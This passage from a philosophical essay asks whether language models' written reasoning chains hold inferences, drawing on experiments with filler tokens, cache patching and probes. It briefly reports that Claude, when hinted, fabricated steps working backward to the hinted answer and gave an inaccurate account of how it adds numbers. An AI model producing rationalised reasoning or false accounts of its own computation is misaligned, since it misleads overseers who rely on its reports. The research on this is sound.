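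*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* mentions a separate estimate of 30 minutes from the UK's AI Security Institute, but only for mathematics. Even eight minutes would be more than Ward and colleagues had expected so soon, since their trend pointed to about seven minutes by 2028 and about 25 by 2030.

Astra also does much better on questions with several hops. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. In four of the prompts, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport is named after the inventor, and the prompts describe the city in different ways.

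| Description of the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

All four questions have the same answer, so a lucky guess should be about equally likely for each. The fall from 100% to 20% therefore suggests that Astra has to work through the extra steps and can't complete them all before it answers. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These are rough figures from a small, informal test, and Subramani acknowledges that Astra might answer some questions without taking every step.

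Subramani estimates that someone who knows the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra missed, far below the time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Human working time is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a pass can take in a row, because a network may do in parallel much of the work that takes people a long time.

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test that comes closer to measuring how many steps a model can do in a row. Its prompts list random calculations on four variables, such as subtracting one from another, and ask only for the final value of one of them. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol when each got half the answers right. Not all of this lead comes from serial computation, because on some long lists with a single variable Astra could predict the result without doing every step.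 Every model scored lower on new versions of the test that use operations chosen to block the most obvious shortcuts, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

OpenAI says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so it isn't clear why Astra improved so much. The company attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Subramani suspects the looped design, which gives the model several chances in one pass to use facts stored in early layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping adds hidden computation in the same way as ordinary layers, so a bigger model could have the same effect.

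Some looped designs would also change what counts as a single pass, because they make the cached states from a late trip through the layers available to the next position on its early trips. Information can then move from late layers back to early ones between positions in the text, without the model writing any tokens, so serial depth grows with the length of the prompt. The limits that complexity theory places on a standard transformer would not apply to such a model, and its processing of the prompt would itself resemble a chain. OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra's cache works. In the discussion of the post, one reader replied that this design would be hard to reconcile with the company's public statements about depth.

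### Who holds the conclusion when models improve

GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra can both write out the steps of the question about Belgrade's airport, but Astra can also name the element at once. So even when both write out the steps, premise 1, that no pass derives the conclusion, is probably true only of Sol. If an inference belongs to the chain only when no pass can make it, Sol's conclusion may belong to its chain and Astra's to a pass. The boundary between questions that need a chain and questions that need only a pass moved a long way within a year, from one model to its successor.

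One response is to accept that attitudes move from chains of passes to single passes as models improve. Similarly, when a ship gets a satellite receiver, one sailor can read off a position that the whole team used to work out together. It isn't arbitrary to say that the team no longer finds the position, because the work has moved.

The comparison fails, however, because the receiver came on board on a particular day, and there is no such point for a model. In Subramani's test, Astra answered the question about Ulm correctly in 31 of 50 attempts. Every attempt ran the same network on the same prompt, so they probably differed mainly in the random draw that picks the token. If so, each pass did nearly the same computation and gave the right answer a probability of around 62%. It would make little sense to say that the pass drew the conclusion in the 31 correct attempts but not in the other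 19. A pass can come more or less close to deriving an answer, and any threshold for when it has done so would be a matter of choice.

Whether a model can answer correctly at once also depends on details that have little to do with who believes what. Astra goes from mostly right to mostly wrong when "Ulm" is replaced with "the birth city of Albert Einstein". It would be odd if the answer belonged to a single pass when the question names the city and to the whole chain when it names the physicist. Ascribing the attitude to a different owner in each case would also explain little, since the two chains could end with the same words and people could use the answers in the same way.

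A defender of chain-level attitudes might deny that the inference has moved, since the newer model may give the answer at once without deriving it from the two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick found something like this in Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters. They converted the vector at each layer into the words it most resembled. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared among these words before the answer did. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually did not appear. In such cases the network seems to go straight from the film to the year, and it is doubtful whether that counts as an inference from two facts.

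The point protects premise 1 in only some of the cases where a model answers correctly at once. A middle term could be present in a form that this method doesn't pick up. And while a direct link between a film and a year is easy to imagine, it is hard to imagine one between Einstein's birthplace and an element when the question connects them through a river and an airport.

The other response is that some questions will always be too hard to answer in a single pass. There is good evidence that such questions exist for current models. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests models with 7 to 32 billion parameters by making them answer before they finish their written reasoning. They often have the answer to school arithmetic problems before they have written anything, but this is rare on problems from a mathematics competition. Yao and colleagues found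 that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, which suggests that each additional hop will be harder to gain than the last. If TC0 and NC1 differ, some lists of swaps will always be too long for a network of fixed depth to work out in one pass.

But a guarantee that some questions will remain out of reach does not identify which ones. Every model Greenblatt tested was near chance at four hops, and Astra now answers some questions of that length. The next model may be able to answer any particular question that is out of reach today, so nobody can use the guarantee to show that a chain must hold the belief that Yoko Ono is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

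The remainder is still enough for the argument, which needs only some chains whose passes do not derive the conclusion. It would even fit the examples of groups fairly well. In a long proof, single passes might reach the easy intermediate results and only the chain might reach the final one, much as Pettit's workers each have views on the premises while their group adopts the conclusion. But the boundary is just as arbitrary as before. The remainder ensures that some conclusions always lie beyond a single pass, but it doesn't explain why those conclusions should have a different kind of owner from the rest.

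## What later steps take from earlier ones

Premise 2 is that the chain derives the conclusion from the premises. This requires later passes to depend on something that earlier passes produced. A model that had computed "Yoko Ono" before writing anything could still write "John Lennon" first, and the text would look the same as if the model had needed to write that name to reach the answer.

An intermediate result can reach a later pass through the written words or through the cached states. The two are easy to confuse because a later pass reads even a written word through the keys and values cached at that word's position. Experiments can tell them apart. An experimenter can replace "John Lennon" in the text with another performer's name and let the network recompute the states. If the answer becomes that performer's spouse, the words carried the result. The experimenter can also keep the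 words and overwrite the cached states with states from a run on a different question. If the answer moves towards that question's answer, the states carried the result.

### How a single pass combines two facts

Researchers have done the same kind of experiment inside a single pass. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located and looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. They found features for Dallas being in Texas, and these led to others for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

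If the model had memorized "Austin" as the answer to the whole question, replacing the Texas features with California ones should not have produced the capital of California. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. But even if the account of the computation is incomplete, the swap shows that the Texas features affected the answer.

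*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) locates the middle term more exactly, in Google's Gemma-2-27B. In one type of prompt, the model has to continue "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," with "Ottawa", though the prompt mentions neither Canada nor capitals. Other prompts pair universities with their countries' telephone codes.

Two attention heads in layer 24 carried the country. In one kind of test, the experimenters ran the model on a prompt about universities and telephone codes that ended with EPFL, a Swiss university. They then copied the two heads' output into a run on a prompt about cities and capitals that ended with Birmingham. This should have moved the second run towards Bern if the heads carried the country, or towards Switzerland's telephone code if they carried a finished answer.

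The results fit the second prediction. Before the change, the other country's capital was typically hundreds or thousands of places down the list of likely next tokens. Afterwards it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time, and first more than 40% of the time. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was much less accurate on these puzzles and had only a weak and noisy version of the same mechanism.

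So when a pass does combine two facts, it can form the middle term, and its answer depends on that term.

### Why the second lookup often comes too late

Biran and colleagues studied why a model can answer correctly about each of two facts yet fail a question that combines them. They used Patchscopes to find when the bridge entity appears. They took the vector at "Imagine" from a given layer and put it into a different prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with a blank name. If the model filled the blank with John Lennon, the vector encoded him.

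Across six models, this method recovered the bridge entity at the end of the song title in 41–78% of cases. In the models with 32 to 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared, on average, between layers 5 and 12. The final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt, on average between layers 13 and 18. The two lookups therefore happen in sequence, and the second can use only the facts stored in the later layers.

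The bridge entity was often present even when the model got the question wrong. In Llama 3 8B it appeared in 46% of both correct and incorrect cases, but at layer 8.9 on average in the correct ones and 11.9 in the incorrect ones. This difference fits the idea that the entity appeared too late to be useful when the model failed. It is less clear in some models, and in the smaller Pythia model the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

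A better test is to let the network run some of its layers again on what it has already computed. Biran and colleagues did this with a method they call back-patching. They recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the recorded vector into the same position at an earlier layer. This adds no information from outside the prompt. Depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions the model had failed.

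These percentages come from a lenient criterion. A network with 32 layers has 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, and a question counts as rescued if any of them works. Some of the rescues could be luck, and using the method requires knowing in advance which pair to choose. Still, success on a third or more of the failures is hard to explain if the network lacked the second fact, which suggests that the fact was often present in layers the computation had already passed.

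Writing "John Lennon" has the effect of a back-patch to the first layer, without anyone having to choose the layers. Unlike a back-patched vector, the name is also in the form the network was trained to take as input, which was decisive in Zhang and Chen's looped networks.

Later passes seem to use written steps as a memory outside the network. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Cabannes and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, that found attention heads which pick up results from earlier written steps and pass them on.

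### Replacing the words with dots

A model that writes steps gets extra positions to compute in as well as extra words. To find out how much the positions contribute, experimenters use filler tokens, such as dots or a count to 300, which add positions but no information about the question.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that in the first tests, in 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written steps of commercial models with rows of periods and found no benefit from the periods. The benefit of the written steps had come from their words. In 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers can learn to use dots for computation, but only when their training includes worked steps for the particular task that the network can carry out in parallel.

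More recent models benefit from filler without such training. The count to 300 that helped Gemini 3 Pro with two-hop questions also raised its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. Google does not publish Gemini's internal states, so those tests could not show what happens inside the model during the count.

Brauer and colleagues therefore studied two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put the filler between the question and the answer, and did not let the models reason in words before answering.

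| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | the age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added | the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of an unnamed word | the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | several linked unknowns, one to be found | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

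As filler, dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, and scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help at all. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model can't use filler that comes before the question to compute anything about it.

Filler dots placed after the question can carry information about it, and the models used them. Without the dots, the position that produces the answer in DeepSeek V3 directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question. With them, that share fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while 13–18% went to the dots. The dots attended to the question and to one another, so the answer position was getting much of its information about the question through the dots.

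Brauer and colleagues then converted the vectors at the dots into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. If the answer was right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had found both facts but failed to combine them.

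### Moving the stored states

Being able to read a number at a dot doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues moved cached states from one question to another. Suppose one prompt asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 93 (128), and another asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93 (167). The experimenters replace the keys and values stored at the dots in the tungsten run with those from the Mozart run. The text does not change, and the model can still read the question about tungsten.

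The experiment used 500 pairs of questions with 100 dots each. The answer to the other question rose from about 96th place among the possible answers to about 11th. The model gave that answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of cases where it had got the other question right and its own question wrong.

The same method worked in the equations task, where each question has a hidden middle value that no model could have memorized and that the model has to calculate from the prompt. Moving the states at the dots raised the other question's answer from about 236th place to about 15th. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, but became the other question's answer in only 6%.

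The position of the states matters too. When the model had to add two facts, the experimenters moved only the states at the 12 positions where the first number was often readable. This had 93% of the effect of moving all the states, while moving the states at all the other positions had very little effect.

Complete swaps were uncommon, so the states at the dots cannot be the only route from question to answer. The answer position could still attend to the original question directly, and the states taken from another run may have conflicted with the rest of this one. But the words stayed the same when the states were replaced, so any change in the answer must have come from the states.

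Sloan, who thinks the cache is irrelevant, is right that the network could recompute these states from the text, but that doesn't mean later positions get everything they need from the words. A row of dots is the same for Mozart as for tungsten, so someone who saw only the dots could not tell which number the model had found.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden numbers and names without knowing what to look for. They gave another language model a list of the 50 tokens most prominent at the dots, and it identified the intermediate results 82–94% of the time. It relied partly on clues such as the names of elements. When the list contained only numbers, its score for DeepSeek V3 on adding two facts fell from 82% to 36%. The lower figure is a better measure of how clearly both numbers can be read from the states at once.

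### Dots add width but no depth

The proof that a single pass cannot go beyond TC0 also applies to filler tokens, because it holds whether the tokens are words or dots. A prompt of $n$ tokens followed by $n^3$ dots still gives a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a transformer that wrote out $n^3$ steps instead could solve any problem in P that takes about $n^3$ steps to solve.

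In the cups example, suppose a network combines a thousand swaps in pairs over ten rounds. Dots could give it extra room to store the combinations from each round. But each round needs the results of the one before, so the rounds have to take place in successive layers, and adding dots doesn't add layers. If the model instead writes down the arrangement after each swap, it can start again from the first layer for the next one.

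Dots suit the task of adding two facts because the network can look up tungsten and carbon at the same time, in different positions. It is less clear why dots help with a two-hop question, where the second lookup needs the result of the first. Each extra position may give the network another attempt at the first lookup, with some attempts succeeding in time for the layers that hold the second fact. This conjecture would explain an improvement only when the pass already had nearly enough layers.

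The equations task, a short sequence of calculations, offers some support for this picture. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the sequence at the answer position, with earlier results in earlier layers and later results in later ones. With 25 dots as filler, the same results appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that computing over dots looks more like an ordinary single pass than a written derivation. They base this on the average pattern in one task, and they don't claim to have shown that the two use different algorithms.

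So far an experimenter had supplied the dots as part of the prompt, but a model can also write them itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts when it was shown examples and told not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots and to 46% when it counted to 25.

A large number of passes is not evidence that a chain has done something a single pass could not. A model answers in one pass when the experimenter supplies 25 dots, but needs more than 25 passes when it writes the dots itself. The network computes the same states at the same positions in both cases, because the next token will be a dot whatever the pass has worked out. The many passes together therefore do no more steps in a row than the single pass does.

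### Vectors in place of words

Some experimental models feed information back to the first layer without writing it as text. This lets them take more steps in a row than a single pass allows, so researchers can use them to test whether written steps help because of the words or because the model starts again at the first layer.

Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, built one such system from small Qwen2.5 models. It reads the question a few tokens at a time. After each group, a small extra module uses the vectors near the top of the stack to write a short thought in ordinary language, which does not become part of the text. Another module compresses the thought into a fixed-size block of vectors, and the network adds this block to the next group of tokens near the bottom of the stack.

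On a set of two-hop questions, the system got 54.9% right, compared with 54.8% for a model that wrote out its steps and 33.5% for one that answered at once. The text of a chain of thought is therefore dispensable, at least for two hops, as long as its content gets back to the lower layers. But feeding something back isn't enough. Coconut, an earlier design that feeds the network's own hidden vectors back to it, got only 33.7%. The likely difference is that the new system learned from examples of the right thoughts in words, whereas Coconut had to discover for itself what to put into its vectors. (On school arithmetic the new system got 42% right and written steps 61%, so the match doesn't extend to every task.)

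Liang and Pan looked inside a small model that reasons in hidden vectors to see whether it really works step by step. The model used a method called CODI, which trains a network to reproduce, in six hidden vectors, the effect that written steps would have had on its internal state just before the answer. The task was a repeated calculation in which each result feeds into the next:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

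The notation means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If the inputs are 7, 9 and 4, the first result is $7 \times 9 + 1 = 64$, which leaves 14, and the second is $14 \times 4 + 1 = 57$, which leaves 7.

For two such calculations, the middle result (14 in the example) was readable in the hidden vectors. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position's access to those vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. When they pasted in early vectors from a problem with a different middle result and the same last input, the answer changed to match the new middle result, so the vectors carried an intermediate step that was not written in words.

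With four or more calculations, only the last one or two results were readable, partly because some multiplications discard most of the information in earlier results. For example, 10 times any whole number leaves one of only five remainders when divided by 50, so the model can ignore much of the sequence before a multiplication by 10. When a prime number replaces 50, multiplication keeps different results distinct unless an input is zero, so all the earlier steps still affect the answer. In that setting, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step work mostly vanished. A model that can carry results forward in vectors may therefore still use shortcuts that avoid doing so.

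### Whether the answer comes before the steps

Models can sometimes work through intermediate steps using dots or hidden vectors instead of words. A model may also write out words that don't affect its answer because it has already computed the answer.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* with probes, small networks trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors. They trained theirs to predict the final answer from the vector at each point in the written reasoning. They used twelve kinds of task and two models: Qwen3-32B, which has a reasoning mode, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks to write short, decisive reasoning.

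In one task, the model has to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. It works through the list in writing and keeps count. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the right answer near the end of the count. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

| | Two digits left to count | One digit left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
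| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The whole list is in the prompt, so a pass with one digit left to count could in principle compute the answer from that digit. The probe found no sign that any pass had done so. When the model had to follow links to find out whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer likewise became readable only after the written reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

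When the models had to answer these two kinds of question immediately, they did little better than chance. This is consistent with the probe results, though the probes alone could have missed an answer that was present in a form they were not trained to detect.

On multiple-choice tests of common sense and academic subjects, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this as a rough impression and not a finished plan, because the early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning, and much less accurate than its answers after reasoning. So even on these tests, the steps often changed the model's answer.

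An Anthropic finding may seem to conflict with this. Claude had to write the second line of a rhyme whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active before Claude began the line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended with "habit", and when they put in features for "green", it ended with "green". The last word depended on a state the model formed many words earlier. Since "rabbit" wasn't yet in the text, that state could affect the last word only through the cache or by shaping the words in between.

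The two findings are compatible. A pass can fix in advance what a later pass will write, but only if it can work that out itself. A model can choose a rhyme in a single pass because several words will do and none of them requires a long calculation. It can't choose whether a count comes out even, because only one answer is correct and finding it may take more calculation than a single pass can do.

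### Cutting, changing and inventing steps

Probes show what information is available, but interventions are needed to show whether the steps make a difference. The simplest intervention is to stop the model from writing the steps. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens of reasoning and then checked whether the probe predicted an answer with high confidence. If it did, they switched the reasoning off and had the model answer directly.

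With a strict standard for confidence, this cut off the reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the academic ones and none of the digit counts. Over all twelve tasks, the model skipped its reasoning on 2.8% of questions and its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points, a net loss of about one answer for every hundred questions on which it skipped the steps. For nearly all of these questions, then, the written reasoning made no difference to whether the model was right. With a looser standard, the model skipped the steps on 6.2% of questions and its accuracy fell by 0.37 points. That is a net loss of about six answers for every hundred questions on which it skipped them, so the steps were starting to make a difference.

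Other experiments keep the steps and test whether later ones use them. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu, Wang and Sui, who trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on artificial tasks and found that the intermediate results it wrote had a causal effect on its answers. Their title compares the tokens of a chain of thought to variables in a computer program, which hold a value until a later line uses it. Their experiment is the closest to changing "John Lennon" in the text, although a small model trained on artificial tasks may depend on its steps more strictly than a large one answering ordinary questions.

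The steps a large model writes sometimes have no connection with its answer, and sometimes the answer determines the steps. Anthropic compared three cases in Claude. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it had worked out the square root of 64, and features for that intermediate result were active. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When the prompt hinted at an answer, the model sometimes worked backward from the hint to find steps that would lead to it.

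The case with the hint is the clearest example of a chain that does not derive its conclusion. The steps may be correct and may even support the answer, but the model wrote them because of the answer. With a different hint, it would presumably have written steps towards a different answer.

Claude's account of its mental arithmetic is wrong in a more innocent way. To add 36 and 59, one path in the network estimates the size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. This explanation comes after the answer, so it could not have contributed to it. The example is a reason not to use a model's description of its reasoning as evidence of how the reasoning went.

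### Which chains satisfy premise 2

The models rely on the written words to make the inference in the question about Russ's spouse, in the digit counts and in long lists of swaps. In the first two cases they do no better than chance when they can't write the steps, and probes detect no answer in the digit counts until the written count is complete. Premise 2 is very probably true of these chains. If a count goes wrong halfway through the list, we should expect the final answer to be wrong too, unless a later step corrects the mistake.

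When Kimi K2.5 writes a row of dots and then solves an equation, the stored states carry the inference. Stored states also carry information when Claude plans a rhyme, though choosing a rhyme is hardly an inference. Premise 2 is also true of the dots. All the passes together get from the equations to the answer, and moving the states in Kimi K2.5's sister models changes the answer, so the earlier positions contribute to it.

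In the hint case, and for many easy common-sense questions, the answer was settled before the model wrote its steps or soon after it began. Premise 2 is false of these chains if "derives" means that the written steps lead to the conclusion. Often the steps weren't needed to reach the answer, because a single pass had already produced it.

A long piece of reasoning can contain all three. Liang and Pan mention studies in which models that write out steps also keep intermediate values in their internal activity, so a later pass may use both a written number and something unwritten from the cache. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to the long reasoning of current models. Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to trace a prompt of a few dozen words, and a model may write thousands of words before it answers.

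In an ordinary transformer, however, stored states let later passes reuse the work of earlier ones, but each layer can still use only results from the layers below it. So if a chain completes a derivation with more consecutive steps than any single pass can perform, the written words must have carried an intermediate result from one pass to a later one.

This makes it harder to defend the view that the chain itself makes the inference. With the dots, each pass can use thousands of numbers that other passes computed, but together the passes take no more steps in a row than one pass could. In the chains that do take more steps, only a few words connect the passes. When the model writes that Russ's spouse is Hay, the pass that names the city needs only the name "Hay" from the earlier passes, and it would name the same city if someone else had typed the sentence.

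## Whether completing a derivation amounts to holding an inference

A model that writes "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing" has reached an answer it could not give immediately. Under premise 3, this is an inference that belongs to the chain, and under premise 4, the chain therefore holds the conclusion. Whether either premise is true depends on what an inference is.

### Computing, deriving and believing

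A model might do any of three things when it names the right city. It might only compute a function, giving "Showing" for Russ and the right city for each other person, as a printed list of questions and answers would. It might also derive the answer from the two facts that support it, so that the answer would change if either fact did. Or it might believe that Russ's spouse was born in Showing.

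Complexity proofs establish which functions a network can compute, and experiments that alter written steps or stored states give evidence that a model derived a conclusion. Neither is direct evidence of belief, because one can derive a conclusion without believing it. A student can derive a theorem from axioms she rejects, and a detective can suppose that the butler is guilty to show that this leads to a contradiction.

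Premise 4 is false if "inference" just means a completed derivation. It would need to add at least that the reasoner believes the premises. Even then, a reasoner who dislikes the conclusion may give up a premise instead. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, counts that as reasoning too.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's main example is a person who believes that it rained last night, and that if it rained last night the streets are wet, and who infers that the streets are wet. The first two beliefs must cause the third, but causation isn't enough for inference. Boghossian borrows a counterexample from Alvin Plantinga. A man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and the stain leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

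Even when one thought directly causes another, the thinker may not have inferred the second from the first. For example, a depressed person's thought that he is having fun might immediately make him think of all the suffering in the world, but this isn't an inference. Boghossian says that in an inference, the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. He calls this the taking condition.

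The condition explains why an ordinary person cannot infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but without the proof, the person cannot see that they support it. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found many more truths about numbers obvious than most people do.

How far a thinker can go in one step therefore varies between thinkers. Someone who needs pen and paper for a proof is still a single thinker, just as Ramanujan was. So a model's need to write out steps does not by itself suggest that a different kind of thing holds its conclusions.

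It is hard to say what taking consists in. It might be a further belief that if the premises are true, then the streets are wet. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that if the reasoner has to add this belief to her premises, she needs another belief to connect the longer list to the conclusion, and so on without end. Taking might instead be following a rule, such as the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". But to apply a rule, she seems to need to notice that it covers her case and work out what it requires. That is itself an inference, so the regress starts again.

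Boghossian had no solution to either regress in 2012, but in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) he says that both can be stopped. In basic cases, it strikes the thinker that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and she needs no inference to see this or to act on it. Similarly, a tennis player can intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and this intention controls her strokes without any reasoning in between.

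The sentence about Hay does not contain the word "so". The model could easily have written "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing. So Russ's spouse was born in Showing", but adding "so" would not itself be taking the facts to support the conclusion. Carroll's point applies to texts as well as to beliefs. A written remark that the facts support the conclusion is one more line, and a forward pass still has to act on it. If anything in a chain plays the part of taking, it must be the way the network moves from one line to the next.

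Boghossian would not accept this as taking. He considers a mechanism inside a person that detects the logical form of her premises and produces the conclusion without her being aware of it. He grants that quick, automatic thinking may work this way, but he wants an account of reasoning that a person does and whose course she can become aware of. In 2018 he explicitly rules out machines, because he is interested in inferences for which the reasoner is responsible, and when a machine reasons badly we blame at most its designers, builders or users.

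People do hold courts and companies responsible for their decisions. On this account, then, a committee might be able to make an inference of its own while a chain of computations could not. The comparison between them would then fail on the very point that premise 3 relies on.

A model can also explain its answers. If asked why it named Showing, it would presumably reply that Russ is married to Hay. Boghossian rejects the proposal that a thinker's reasons are whatever she would cite if asked, because citing something afterwards cannot make it the cause of her conclusion. Claude, for example, gives a mistaken account of how it adds two numbers.

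### Following a rule

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks that reasoning is following a rule. In his view, to follow a rule is to be disposed to act in a certain way and for the act to seem right relative to the rule, and to act on that disposition. If you ask someone to pick a number at random, her state of mind may dispose her to pick 125, but the choice will not seem right to her in the way that "125" seems right when she adds 68 and 57.

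An answer can seem right to a reasoner without her having a feeling about it, but she must be open to correction, which means she would stop regarding the answer as right if she checked it and got a different one. Someone who says that nine sixes are 54 can check by taking 6 from 60, even if she never does, but someone who picks a number at random has nothing to check.

Broome argues that this account meets the taking condition without a regress. On his view, if someone is disposed to believe the conclusion when she believes the premises, and doing so seems right to her, she already implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion.

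A chain comes closer to meeting Broome's account than Boghossian's. Balesni and colleagues' models could write out the steps even for the held-out triplets, so they had learned a general way to get from a person to a spouse's birthplace, not just a habit about Russ. It doesn't matter that the underlying process is automatic, since Broome points out that automatic processes also move your fingers when you sign a letter, and signing is still something you do.

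Openness to correction matters more. The pass that produces "Showing" ends when it does so, and only something that continues afterwards can check the answer and withdraw it. So on Broome's account the reasoner has to last longer than a pass. This is the best support any of these accounts gives premise 3. But it supports anything that outlasts the pass, and the chain also ends, by definition, once the model has answered. If the user then writes "Are you sure?", the check takes place in another chain.

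The probability a pass gives to "Showing" is not a good measure of whether the answer seems right. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Keeling and Street that no reliable method converts a word's probability into a degree of confidence in what a sentence says. A network may give a high probability to a word for reasons unrelated to whether the resulting sentence is true.

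Other philosophers think Broome leaves something out. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, objects that reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own view of her evidence, and that following rules does not seem to capture this. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) rejects the taking condition as a test for theories of inference and proposes another, modelled on Moore's paradox, in which it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true. It would be similarly absurd to conclude that the streets are wet while denying that one's premises are any reason to think so.

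An experimenter could try this on a chain by asking the model, after it has written the sentence about Hay, whether Hay's birthplace has any bearing on where Russ's spouse was born. A reasoner ought to find that sentence and a "no" unacceptable together, even though both can be written on the same sheet of paper.

### Inference without awareness

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require less of a reasoner than Boghossian or Broome does. They hold that one thought must lead to another in the right way, but that the thinker need not be aware of it.

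They cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds and then saw "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made "q" come to mind more readily, but flashing "q" did not do the same for "p". If the sentence had merely led people to associate the two, the effect should have worked in both directions, so the participants seem to have unknowingly drawn only the valid inference, from "p" to "q".

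Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such a step a bare inferential transition. It follows a logical rule built into the system and depends on the structure of the thoughts, not their subject. It also responds to evidence. If you learn that bananas are really red, you will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. By contrast, an association between two things weakens only when you keep meeting one without the other, however good your reasons for dropping it.

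Whether a chain makes a step like this depends on the wording of its answer. In the sentence about Hay, the passes that give "Hay" and "Showing" each recall a single fact. The grammar joins these facts by placing "Hay" and "The person Russ is married to" side by side as names for the same person. The model therefore states the conclusion by completing the second premise, without a further step. One could say that only a reader who understands the sentence makes the inference. A defender of the chain could answer that the model follows the rule by using the same sentence pattern for every triplet.

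The longer version, which ends with "So Russ's spouse was born in Showing", does contain a logical step, so it is clearer that an inference has taken place. But the pass that produces the second "Showing" has both premises in its context, and current models can easily combine two facts from a prompt. That pass could make the inference by itself, so it is less clear that the inference belongs only to the chain.

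Transformers can learn rules that do not depend on content. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs where one variable may take its value from a second, and the second from a third. The network learned to follow these links whatever the variables and values were, which is much like getting from Russ to Hay to Showing. Models trained on ordinary text are less consistent. Kim and colleagues found that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that world knowledge can override it when the two conflict.

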